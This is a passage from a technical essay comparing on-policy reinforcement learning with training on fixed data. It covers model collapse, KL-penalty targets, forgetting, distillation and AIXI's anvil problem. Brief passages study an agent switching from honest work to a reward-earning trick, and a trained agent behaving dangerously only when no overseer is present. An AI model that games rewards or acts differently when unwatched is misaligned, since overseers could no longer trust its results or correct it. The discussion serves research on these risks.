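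Whether the old data are kept or replaced matters more than whether models train on model-written text at all. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. The loss on real stories kept rising when each generation's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the original ones. Using more stories that were all model-written only slowed the increase, so the amount of data alone did not explain the benefit. Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown that in a simple linear model the error grows without limit if each generation's data replace the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues extend that analysis and prove that the error stays below a fixed bound if data accumulate. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes later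 findings that accumulation prevents collapse only under some regularity conditions.

In *Lecture 7* of his course on training language models after pretraining, Nathan Lambert calls model collapse an outdated worry. He attributes it to loops in which one model trains on its own unfiltered text, and says developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several teacher models, and removing duplicates and poor text. That seems right about how datasets are currently built. But on-policy reinforcement learning replaces its data at every step. It also carries its parameters over from one step to the next, which *SIGMA* (2026) warns can magnify small changes. On-policy training therefore depends on the reward, or on some tie to the starting model, to prevent drift.

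### A corpus and a reward compared

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A (right) and B (wrong), and a single logit sets the model's probability p of giving A. If a corpus contains the question followed by A, each pass pushes the logit up by 1 − p. If the model instead samples its own answer and earns a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, only samples of A move the logit, so the expected push is p · (1 − p).

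| Probability of A | Push from a corpus containing A | Expected push from on-policy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Training on a corpus changes the model most when the model is most wrong, whereas on-policy reward then changes it very little, because the model must produce the right answer before that answer can be rewarded. If the right answer, A, has a probability of 0.001, a group of eight samples contains it with probability 1 − 0.999^8, or about 0.8 percent. The other 99 percent of groups contain only wrong answers and have no effect under GRPO. Even a group of 64 samples would include A only about 6 percent of the time.

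With exact expected gradients and a step size of 0.1, training on a corpus takes about 21 steps to raise the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.5, and training with a reward takes about 65. Starting from 0.001, corpus training takes about 79 steps and reward training more than 10,000. GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps a little, but only after the model samples A. With this division, a single A among eight answers pushes the logit by 0.33 instead of 0.11.

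Someone must already have written down A for it to be in the corpus, whereas the reward only requires a way of recognising it.

The same multiplication by p affects which of several good answers a model learns. The AI alignment research group Geodesic studied a toy model with one logit for each of three actions. The expected gradient for each logit is the action's probability times its advantage. If two actions earn the same reward, the one that starts out more likely gets the larger update, which makes it more likely still. Geodesic proves that the ratio of their probabilities keeps growing under exact gradients. With finite samples, even two actions that start with equal probabilities can diverge, depending on which one the model happens to sample early.

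In another version, one action stands for honest work that succeeds 80 percent of the time, and another for a trick that always earns the reward. If the trick starts out rare enough, the policy first learns to do honest work, then switches to the trick with enough further training. These examples illustrate the mathematics, and Geodesic says they do not establish that language models behave the same way.

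### A target set in advance

It is tempting to conclude that on-policy training gives up any fixed standard, since the model's data now depend on the model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this conclusion can be wrong. Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty for departing from the starting model, p_0. The objective is then

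J(θ) = E[R(x)] − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_0),

where x comes from the current model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL(p_θ ‖ p_0), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p_θ(x)/p_0(x)) over the current model's samples. It is zero only if the two models agree.

Define a new distribution by

p*(x) = p_0(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for R(x) and substituting it into the objective gives

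J(θ) = β · log Z − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p*).

The first term does not depend on θ, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the divergence from p*. The starting model, the reward function and β determine p* before training begins. Pretraining also minimises a divergence, KL(D ‖ p_θ), from the corpus to the model.

With β = 0.5 in the two-answer example, exp(R/β) is e², or about 7.4, for A and 1 for B. If A's initial probability is 0.2, its target probability is 0.2 · 7.4 / (0.2 · 7.4 + 0.8), or about 0.65. Once the model reaches 0.65, the penalty balances the reward and the expected update is zero, as it is for a predictor that matches its corpus. If A's initial probability is 0.001, its target is only about 0.007.

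On this view, on-policy sampling is only one way to reach this target. A developer could instead draw answers from the starting model, keep every A and a random 13.5 percent (1/e²) of the Bs, and store the results. About 65 percent of the stored answers would be A, and ordinary log-loss training on this fixed corpus would take the model to the same 0.65.

The formula also has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(R/β) as the likelihood of some evidence. If the reward for a text is β times the log of its probability of passing a test, p* is exactly the starting model's distribution over texts, given that the text passed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses this result to treat a model trained with reinforcement learning as a predictor that developers have conditioned on something. That condition need not be a fact about the world, since a reward that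 favours flattery conditions the model on its text being flattering.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the same result for multi-step rollouts. When an environment's responses are partly random, a policy generally can't reach p*, because the formula also makes lucky responses more likely, which the policy doesn't control. In the box game, p* would make the prize more likely to be in the chosen box. The best available policy is still fixed in advance, provided the environment always responds to the same actions with the same probabilities.

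The argument is correct under its assumptions, but many training runs do not meet them. Some omit the penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* does so to encourage exploration, and *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* reports that developers often weaken or remove it when they can check answers mechanically. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the responses with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward function and perfect exploration. Unlike model collapse, it moves in a direction set by the reward.

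If several responses tie for the highest reward, the objective without a penalty does not determine how to divide the probability among them. Suppose two right answers start with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05. A penalty keeps their ratio at 3 to 1 in the target. Without one, the more likely answer pulls further ahead in Geodesic's model, and in practice the result also depends on which answers happen to be sampled. *Through a Distributional Lens* argues that on-policy training still tends to find the solution nearest to the starting model. This is exactly true if a filter removes the wrong answers from the model's own samples and the model then fits the rest perfectly, because the right answers keep their original ratio. Geodesic's result shows that gradient steps do not always preserve that ratio.

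The target can also move during training. In the iterative version of GRPO, DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference model with the current one. With β = 0.5, two such replacements would raise the target for A from 0.65 to 0.93 and then to 0.99. These targets are predictable if the reward stays fixed. But DeepSeek also retrained the reward model on the policy's latest samples, so later targets depend on what the model happened to write earlier.

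Finally, the target doesn't show how long training would take to reach it. With DeepSeek's penalty weight of β = 0.04, exp(R/β) is about 72 billion for a reward of 1. An answer with a starting probability of one in a million would have a target probability above 99.99 percent, but at first only about one in 125,000 groups of eight samples would include it. (The formula doesn't apply exactly to GRPO, because GRPO normalises rewards.) Real runs stop long before they reach such a target, so the penalty may have little effect on where they end. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point.

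On-policy sampling removes causal separation even when the goal of training is fixed, because the current model generates the text it learns from and so determines which parts of the target it can learn. On-policy sampling does not by itself make the goal depend on the path training takes.

### Methods between the two

*DeepSeekMath* describes several training methods with one formula, in which each update averages ∇log p_θ, multiplied by a coefficient, over some source of text. The methods differ in the source and the coefficient. On-policy distillation, which became common later, fits the same pattern.

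| Method | Source of the text | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A fixed dataset | 1 |
| Filtered fine-tuning, one round | The starting model | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Filtered fine-tuning, online | The current model | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| GRPO | The current model | Advantage within the group |
| On-policy distillation | The current model | Log of the teacher's probability over the student's |

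In filtered fine-tuning, or rejection sampling fine-tuning, the model writes solutions, a filter discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest with log-loss. In the two-answer example, only A passes the filter, so each retained sample pushes the logit by 1 − p, as it would in a corpus. But when p is 0.001, the model must write about 1,000 answers for each one that passes.

In a single round, the starting model writes all the samples before training begins, so they form a fixed corpus that the model in training can't affect. In the online version, the current model keeps writing new samples. The expected update is then the policy gradient for a reward of 1 or 0, scaled by the share of samples that pass.

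People can filter a model's samples without intending to train anything. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, users choose one to enlarge, and a public dataset collects the enlarged pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse repeated training on such choices in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They assume that a user picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(R), where R measures how much the user likes it. With very many candidates, one round of choosing and refitting multiplies each output's probability by exp(R), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A's probability therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.40 after one round and 0.65 after two.

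That is the target from the previous example. Ferbach and colleagues show that, in general, t rounds have the same effect as reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. The training step uses plain log-loss with no reward term, but the users' choices supply a reward. After many rounds, only the top-rated outputs remain, in the same relative proportions as at the start.

The result can depend on the starting conditions if users' tastes change along with the model. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that people gradually come to like what the model shows them. If each model trains only on its predecessor's selected outputs, any output with a distinct set of features can take over, provided it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's probabilities and the users' tastes. Mixing in a large enough share of data from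 a fixed source makes the process reach the same end point from any starting conditions.

A filter's errors also affect the model trained on its output. In Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, a verifier accepts or rejects each sample according to its imperfect estimate of the truth. An image model that had seen only 500 real handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds of training on its accepted samples, but deteriorated badly without the verifier. However, Yi and colleagues prove that in a linear model, repeated training converges to the verifier's estimate, so early gains can stop or reverse if that estimate is biased. We would expect this from the zero-gradient identity, because once the real data are gone, only the verifier's choices push the model in any particular direction.

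On-policy distillation replaces the reward with a second model, the teacher. The student generates a response, and the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it. Each token's weight is the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's, so the student learns to favour tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than it does. As in DAgger, an expert provides guidance on situations that the learner's own actions produce.

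Suppose the teacher gives A a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.2. Training on the teacher's answers would push the student's logit by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and on-policy distillation would push it by 0.57 in expectation. Both pushes reach zero when the student reaches 0.9. If the student starts at 0.001, the teacher's answers push by 0.899 and on-policy distillation by only 0.009, so on-policy distillation still pushes weakly on an answer the student rarely gives, even when the teacher gives it a high probability. However, a fixed teacher does provide a fixed target for every context the student reaches.

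Some developers now use this method to combine the skills of several specialised models into one. *Through a Distributional Lens* says that the final versions of GLM 5 and DeepSeek V4 learned this way from expert models and had no reinforcement learning of their own. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information. In Lambert's description of the coding model Composer 2.5, a judge looks for common bugs in the model's work and inserts a hint. The model then learns to produce without the hint what it would have written with it. If the teacher shares the student's parameters, the training target changes as the student learns.

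Developers can also combine a corpus with on-policy samples. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) averages a supervised gradient and a reinforcement-learning gradient at each step, and mentions growing interest in using reinforcement learning during pretraining. One way is to let the model write reasoning before it predicts the next token of a fixed corpus, and to reward reasoning that improves the prediction. If the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", and 0.88 once it has written a note identifying the quotation, the note reduces the log-loss by one bit.

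Write c for the corpus text so far, z for the sampled reasoning and y for the next corpus token. If the reward is log p_θ(y | c, z), the gradient of its expected value is the average over z of

log p_θ(y | c, z) · ∇log p_θ(z | c) + ∇log p_θ(y | c, z).

The first term is a policy gradient for the reasoning, with the quality of the prediction as the reward. The second is the ordinary pretraining gradient for the corpus token y, except that the context now includes text the model wrote. The model can't change y, so it can't earn a reward by making the corpus itself easier to predict. But its reasoning does change the context in which it learns to predict y. Training also doesn't reinforce reasoning that the model never samples, even if that reasoning would have improved the prediction.

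## Measured differences between training on own samples and on fixed data

The policy gradient weights each response by its current probability. On-policy training should therefore mostly strengthen what a model already does and disturb the rest of its behaviour less than training on text from other sources. Researchers have tested both expectations, mostly on open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

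### The range of problems a model can solve

Average accuracy can rise either because a model has learned to solve new problems or because it has become more reliable on problems it could already solve. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

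Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves the first 5 percent of the time and the second 2 percent. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero, so pass@1 rises from 3.5 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on mathematics problems with versions trained by GRPO to give correct answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark once both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. They found the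 same pattern in programming and problems with images.

Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The pattern also held for programming, where a guess will almost never pass all the tests. A loss of randomness doesn't fully explain the result either, because the trained model still fell behind with its sampling temperature raised to match the base model's entropy.

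They conclude that the trained models' solutions were already within the base models' reach, and they cite Zhao and colleagues (2025) among earlier studies that trace reflective behaviour in such models to pretraining. One piece of their evidence is thin, because they measured the probabilities the base model gave to the trained model's solutions on only two problems. They also found that a model trained on text from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. Outside text can contain solutions that a model would almost never sample, but in this comparison it also came from a more capable model.

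Liu and colleagues (2025) reply in *ProRL* that reinforcement learning can find new solutions if it runs for long enough on unfamiliar tasks. They report tasks on which their 1.5-billion-parameter model always succeeded after training, while the base model never did. But no feasible number of failed attempts can prove that the base model had no chance of finding a solution. If a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10 percent of the time, it solves the problem once in 10^20 attempts on average. Raising the success rate per step to 95 percent raises the overall rate to 36 percent. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, because the base model could already take every step, but nobody could in practice have obtained the full solution by sampling from it.

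Bansal and colleagues add that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the training that preceded it. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saving copies along the way. They then trained some copies directly with reinforcement learning, some with supervised fine-tuning, and some with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on the same questions. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on grade-school mathematics from about 2 to about 18 percent. Pass@32 also rose, so the model was solving a wider range of problems. After fine-tuning, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a model refines the worked solutions it has already seen and must find its own if it hasn't seen any.

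This can't fully explain the earlier result, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics tests. But they allowed many more attempts, and a base model that is behind at 32 attempts could be ahead at 256. Their base models may also have seen many worked solutions in pretraining. The findings of Bansal and colleagues are also limited, because before 10 billion tokens some training runs failed to improve depending on the random seed, and the reported results come from the successful ones.

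On harder, competition-style problems, direct reinforcement learning did worse than the standard sequence. Using a model with four times as many parameters did not increase the gain from direct reinforcement learning, but adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining increased it substantially. This fits the earlier derivation that a model cannot learn from answers it never samples. Fixed data can also provide more variety than a model's own samples. When the fine-tuning data had about 23 solutions per question instead of one, fine-tuning alone beat reinforcement learning when models had 8 or 32 attempts at each question.

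### Forgetting

Training a model on one task often makes it worse at others. In the same experiments, supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered average scores on six unrelated benchmarks by 4 to 8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied this difference by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting, even without a penalty for departing from the starting model.

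In reinforcement learning, unlike in fine-tuning, the model writes the training text, and training pushes it away from wrong answers. Either difference might matter here. To separate their effects, Shenfeld and colleagues used four methods to train on the science questions.

| Method | Who writes the answers | Does training use wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model | Yes |
| Filtered fine-tuning, online | The current model | No |
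| SimPO | Outside sources | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Outside sources | No |

The first two methods gave similar results, with little forgetting. The last two also gave similar results, but with more forgetting. The source of the text therefore mattered more than the use of wrong answers.

The proposed explanation is that many different policies can solve a task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the starting model. Closeness here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p_0 ‖ p_θ), averaged over the starting model's answers to questions from the new task. In the language models, this divergence accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

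Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea more fully on a small image classifier that had learned to recognise digits and clothing. The new task was to say whether a digit was even or odd by answering with any digit of the same kind, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. Fine-tuning on arbitrary correct labels made the classifier forget more about clothing than reinforcement learning did. The divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. But when they chose the correct labels closest to the classifier's original outputs, fine-tuning on those fixed labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

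On-policy sampling is thus one way to stay near the starting model, and well-chosen fixed data can do the same. The three-layer image classifier presumably has no representation of its own training, yet its outputs shaped what it learned. Finding the same effect in a language model is therefore no evidence that the model represents its influence on its data or tries to use that influence.

The effect of training on a model's own samples depends partly on when they were drawn. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), models fine-tuned on samples from the initial model forgot a great deal, while those that drew new samples at the start of each pass through the data forgot less. This is hard to explain by the data's closeness to the initial model alone, since that model's own samples should be about as close as data can be. In *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 report from the AI company Thinking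 Machines, Qwen3-32B got worse at following instructions after fine-tuning on its own samples. The report offers a possible reason. As in model collapse, training on any finite batch changes the model slightly, so the stored samples then come from an earlier version of it.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes instead that forgetting comes from tokens in outside data that contradict the model's confident predictions. Such tokens are rare in a model's own samples, and ignoring them during fine-tuning almost eliminated forgetting on the benchmarks tested. The match between student and teacher also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on solutions written by a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a second Qwen model. The second Qwen model even beat the reinforcement-learning models on one unfamiliar science benchmark.

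Tests of whether the divergence predicts forgetting have given mixed results. *GFT* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning produced the largest divergence and the most forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), forgetting rose with divergence on one dataset but often fell with it on another, though each correlation was calculated from only six models. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues report a model that forgot less after reinforcement learning despite a larger divergence. This is not a direct test, because they applied reinforcement learning after fine-tuning and measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one.

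Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, training vision-language models on five tasks in sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 62.8 percent on each task just after learning it, but 40.3 percent across all five at the end. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the average fell from 59.3 to 48.5 percent, a smaller but still large drop.

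Luo and colleagues argue that the important quantity is how far the model's behaviour drifts on the old tasks, and they prove that this drift puts an upper bound on the loss of reward there. Divergence on the new task is a good substitute only when that task resembles the old ones. That would explain why new-task divergence worked so well as a measure in the original experiments and less reliably elsewhere. It also fits their finding that penalizing this divergence slowed learning without consistently improving final accuracy.

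### On-policy data without a reward for success

Ordinary reinforcement learning differs from fine-tuning in both the source of the text and the kind of feedback. In principle, on-policy distillation changes only the source, because the teacher gives feedback on each token instead of a reward for success.

Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with solutions written by another model, which brought it to 60 percent on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 percent with about 77,000 prompts. The company estimated by extrapolation that reaching 70 percent by continuing to train on fixed solutions would have taken about 2 million prompts in total. The fixed solutions and the on-policy feedback came from different teachers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on the model's own samples.

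Another of the company's experiments better isolates the effect of the feedback. Its researchers trained the base model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps. Both runs used the learner's own samples, but reinforcement learning gave one score per solution, while the teacher scored every token. The copy also didn't have to search for good strategies, because the teacher had already found them.

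On-policy distillation can also restore lost behaviour. After Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, Qwen3-8B's score for following instructions fell from 85 to 79 percent. Distillation from the original model raised the retrained model's score to 83 percent, and its score on questions about the documents rose from 36 to 41 percent.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) classifies these methods by whether the dataset or the learner supplies the contexts in which the model receives feedback. Nie tested the idea on Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) as the task and two other benchmarks to measure forgetting. One fine-tuning run was gentle and another was deliberately harsh. The damaged model from the harsh run then served as a teacher.

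| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Gentle fine-tuning | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| Harsh fine-tuning | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| On-policy distillation from the harsh model | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% |

The student beat its damaged teacher on all three tests. Nie argues that the teacher still gave useful guidance in the contexts the student reached, even though the teacher did badly in the contexts it reached itself. A simpler possibility is that the student copied only some of the damage, since it scored between the teacher and the starting model on the two forgetting tests. Training another student on text the damaged teacher wrote would help decide between these explanations, but Nie reports no such run. The good results for gentle fine-tuning also show that fixed data does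 not necessarily cause forgetting.

Distance from the starting model did not explain the differences either. The harsh model and its student had drifted almost equally far by Nie's main measure, which compares the words in their outputs, but the student kept much more of its earlier ability. Results also depended heavily on the form of the feedback. When the teacher supplied only next-token probabilities, GSM8K accuracy fell to 4 percent, so Nie had the teacher write short continuations instead. Thinking Machines used token-by-token feedback successfully with larger models, so the method probably does not cause this drop in general.

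### How much comes from imitation

Some AI safety researchers argue that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation, meaning pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. They base this partly on how much information each kind of training provides. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per rollout, and only about 0.01 bits if the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, whereas in pretraining the model can learn something from every token. By one rough estimate, if half of a model's training compute went to reinforcement learning, the model would get about 0.01 percent of its information from it.

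Imitation and reinforcement learning can also be compared by how much each raises the chance of success. Suppose an untrained network would complete a task with probability 10^−100, imitation raises this to 0.1 percent, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90 percent. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, imitation contributes 322 bits and reinforcement learning about 10. The probabilities are invented, but Yue and colleagues provide some support for the 0.1 percent figure, since their base models could solve many hard problems within a few hundred attempts.

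The bit count is a poor guide to where a model's goals come from, because some bits matter much more than others. A model may store thousands of facts about local bakeries that have no effect on how it pursues a goal. A disposition to check its work, or to get a high score by any available means, might take very little information to specify and still affect almost everything it does. Defenders of the imitation view largely accept that some bits matter more. They agree that going from 0.1 to 90 percent turns a useless tool into a useful one, and some of them think that even a little reinforcement learning can make a model more ruthless.

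They also point out that models' written reasoning is still mostly readable. Imitating human text produces readable reasoning, but rewarding correct answers does nothing directly to preserve it, so one might expect heavy reinforcement learning to make the reasoning much stranger. Its continued readability is some evidence that reinforcement learning has not completely remade the models. It is weaker evidence against smaller changes, because a model can write ordinary sentences while choosing their content in a new way.

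Spending doesn't show which kind of training contributes more, either. Informal estimates from 2026 put reinforcement learning at about 20 percent of training compute for leading models, and some guesses exceed half, but these rest partly on public models and on inference about private ones. Even an exact figure would mainly reflect what developers expect to gain from more compute. Because pretraining has diminishing returns, a company might sensibly move money to reinforcement learning even if pretraining had contributed far more in total.

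There may be no single correct way to divide credit between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Experiments with extra mathematical text by Bansal and colleagues showed that the gain from reinforcement learning depends on what pretraining has made likely enough to sample, so the two contributions aren't simply additive. Distillation makes the division harder still, because a model fine-tuned on solutions from a teacher trained with reinforcement learning is imitating, but may be imitating a strategy that reinforcement learning found. It would be easier to find out which tasks a leading model can do after reinforcement learning that its base model could not do in thousands of attempts.

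## What still lies outside the model during reinforcement learning

On-policy reinforcement learning makes a model's training data depend causally on the model, but only through the responses it writes. In the standard setup, nearly everything else about the run remains as the developers set it.

### What a training run holds fixed

Suppose a developer uses GRPO to train an agent to fix software bugs. Each episode begins with a bug report and a fresh copy of a project. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands. The training program then runs the project's tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass. The developer holds five things fixed:

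- The prompts come from a list of tasks that the developer settled before the run.
- The reward function gives the same reward to the same episode every time.
- A reset returns the project to its starting state after every episode, so a model that has just fixed a bug finds it back in place on the next attempt.
- The update rule turns rewards into parameter changes by the same formula throughout.
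- The hardware, and the software that runs the model and the tests, keep working whatever the model writes.

Write q for the task, a_t for the model's action at step t, o_t for what the environment returns, and h_t for everything that came before the action. The probability of a whole episode is

P(q) · Π p_θ(a_t | h_t) · E(o_t | h_t, a_t),

with the product running over all steps. P is the developer's distribution over tasks and E describes how the environment responds. Only p_θ depends on the parameters, so the gradient of the log-probability is

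Σ ∇log p_θ(a_t | h_t).

P and E have dropped out, which is why a training program can estimate the policy gradient without knowing how the environment works.

The formula also shows that causal separation is only partly lost. Episodes now depend on θ, but only through the model's choice of actions. If an update doubles the chance that the model runs a certain command in a certain situation, the data will contain that command twice as often in that situation, but the update doesn't change what the command prints.

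AIXI's hypotheses have the same form, with actions as inputs. In Soares's picture of a wall with slits, reinforcement learning opens the second slit, which moves the network from the position of Solomonoff's predictor to AIXI's.

In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit similarly describes a base model as a strange limiting case of active inference, a theory on which perceiving and acting are parts of one process. During pretraining, the model takes in tokens as sensory input and never acts. After deployment, its outputs change the world because people post them online or act on them. Reinforcement learning lets the model act during training as well, though usually in a small artificial world that the developer resets.

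The comparison with AIXI is imperfect. AIXI receives its reward as part of its percept, whereas GRPO doesn't need to show the model its reward, because the training program uses the reward to change the parameters. Each update also changes the network's rule for choosing actions, whereas AIXI's rule is fixed. In this respect the network is more like Emmy, whom the world can change by routes other than her senses. But the software project in the example doesn't contain the network's parameters or the computer it runs on, so the model is still not part of the world it practises in.

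A network can be in AIXI's causal position without having AIXI's blind spots, because nothing on the list above prevents it from representing itself, its training or the machine it runs on.

### The anvil problem

The best-known objection to AIXI is that it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection, and Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) defends the objection against a series of proposed fixes.

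None of AIXI's hypotheses describes AIXI's own computation, so none implies that dropping an anvil on a particular machine would end it. AIXI tries to predict what its sensors will show after the anvil lands. If it has spent its whole life in a laboratory, it will probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If grit has sometimes blurred its camera, it might expect a clearer view once the lens is out of the way. It also plans as if it will pick the best action at every later step, even after the anvil lands. So it treats dropping the anvil like any other experiment, worth trying if the possible gain is large enough.

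Bensinger argues that AIXI might still harm itself even if a person trained it to be careful by lowering its reward whenever it lifted the anvil or approached a cliff. It would learn which dangers its trainers recognise, but might walk into others. It might also suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff, which mild punishments near the edge would not rule out. Because it predicts so well, it would notice that punishment comes only when someone's hand is near the button, and might go to the edge when nobody is there.

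Another fix adds programs that halt, so that AIXI can assign some probability to its percepts stopping. Suppose the simplest program that fits its experience prints percepts forever, and that a clause making it stop when the anvil lands would take 20 more bits. The longer program starts with about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. Both make the same predictions until the anvil lands, so no earlier experience can change their relative weights. Death seems a simple hypothesis to a person because she already regards herself as one body among many, but AIXI only compares programs that could have produced its percepts, and the simplest of those keep producing them.

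Defenders of AIXI reply that it doesn't need the concept of death. To AIXI, destruction is the same as seeing black forever while receiving some fixed reward, perhaps the worst possible, and its hypotheses already include programs that print such a stream. It may not know beforehand that an anvil has this effect, but every learner, including humans, is ignorant about actions nobody has tried. AIXI only has to learn how percepts depend on actions, which doesn't require a model of its own algorithm.

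The reply refutes the claim that AIXI cannot represent the outcome at all, but it leaves open how much weight AIXI would give that outcome. Every punishment in AIXI's past has eventually stopped, so a program that predicts an endless blank after the anvil needs a special clause, much as a halting program does. A person who watches others die can conclude that the same could happen to her. AIXI could watch a twin being destroyed, but it has no hypothesis on which it and the twin are the same kind of thing. AIXI would learn something from near misses. Bensinger doubts that it could extend the lesson to dangers unlike those its trainers had foreseen, while AIXI's defenders think such extrapolation is what Solomonoff induction does best.

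People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, although they know they have bodies, so human caution depends a good deal on something like a built-in punishment signal. The fact that humans don't drop anvils on their heads is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Bensinger's claim that they reason differently from AIXI.

### Learning from actions the agent did not choose

A later proposal is meant to repair AIXI without giving it a model of itself. It concerns what AIXI learns when someone interferes with its actions.

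Suppose engineers attach an electrode to a robot that AIXI controls. While a red lamp is on, the electrode sometimes changes the command "right arm" to "left arm". AIXI's definition specifies what it does only after histories it could have produced itself, so someone has to decide how it should treat the altered commands. The usual choice is to take the recorded actions as given. The record then reads "left arm commanded, left arm moved", so AIXI sees nothing odd. It treats the altered commands as a video game player would treat the bad moves a clumsy friend made before handing over the controller, which are not evidence about the game's rules.

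Under the proposed alternative, the agent ignores the record of its actions and, at each step, works out from its percepts alone which actions it would have chosen in the past. It now finds that it chose the right arm but saw the left arm move, and that this happened only while the lamp was on. AIXI can represent a good explanation for this, which is an environment that sometimes changes the agent's actions. The physical laws that explain the electrode also imply that a falling anvil would permanently change the agent's actions and probably prevent it from receiving any later reward.

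Write μ for the environment, f for the rule by which tampering replaces one action with another, and μ_f for the environment that results from counting the tampering as part of it. If V is expected total reward, then

V(modified AIXI with tampering f, in μ) = V(ordinary AIXI, in μ_f).

The modified agent handles tampering exactly as well as AIXI handles any other rule of its environment, provided a program could carry out the tampering.

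The repair is partial because the agent still can't believe that its choices depend on a physical brain, and engineers must do some harmless tampering before they give it access to anvils. Nobody has shown how well the argument applies to approximations that a real computer could run, which might mistake their own past errors for tampering.

Some language models can already make this kind of comparison. Llama-3.1-70B did so in the haggis experiment, without anyone defining its behaviour after actions it had not chosen.

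### AIXI's alleged flaws in a trained network

Bensinger traces three flaws in AIXI to its Cartesian design: it seems to believe that it cannot be destroyed, it cares only about its own inputs, and it has no interest in improving itself. Reinforcement learning alone does not give a network any of these flaws, although it can produce behaviour that resembles some of them.

A network trained on text about failed servers, deleted files and retired chatbots can represent the destruction of a system like itself. It can also apply what it has learned about other programs to itself, which is the inference AIXI cannot make. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model does so.

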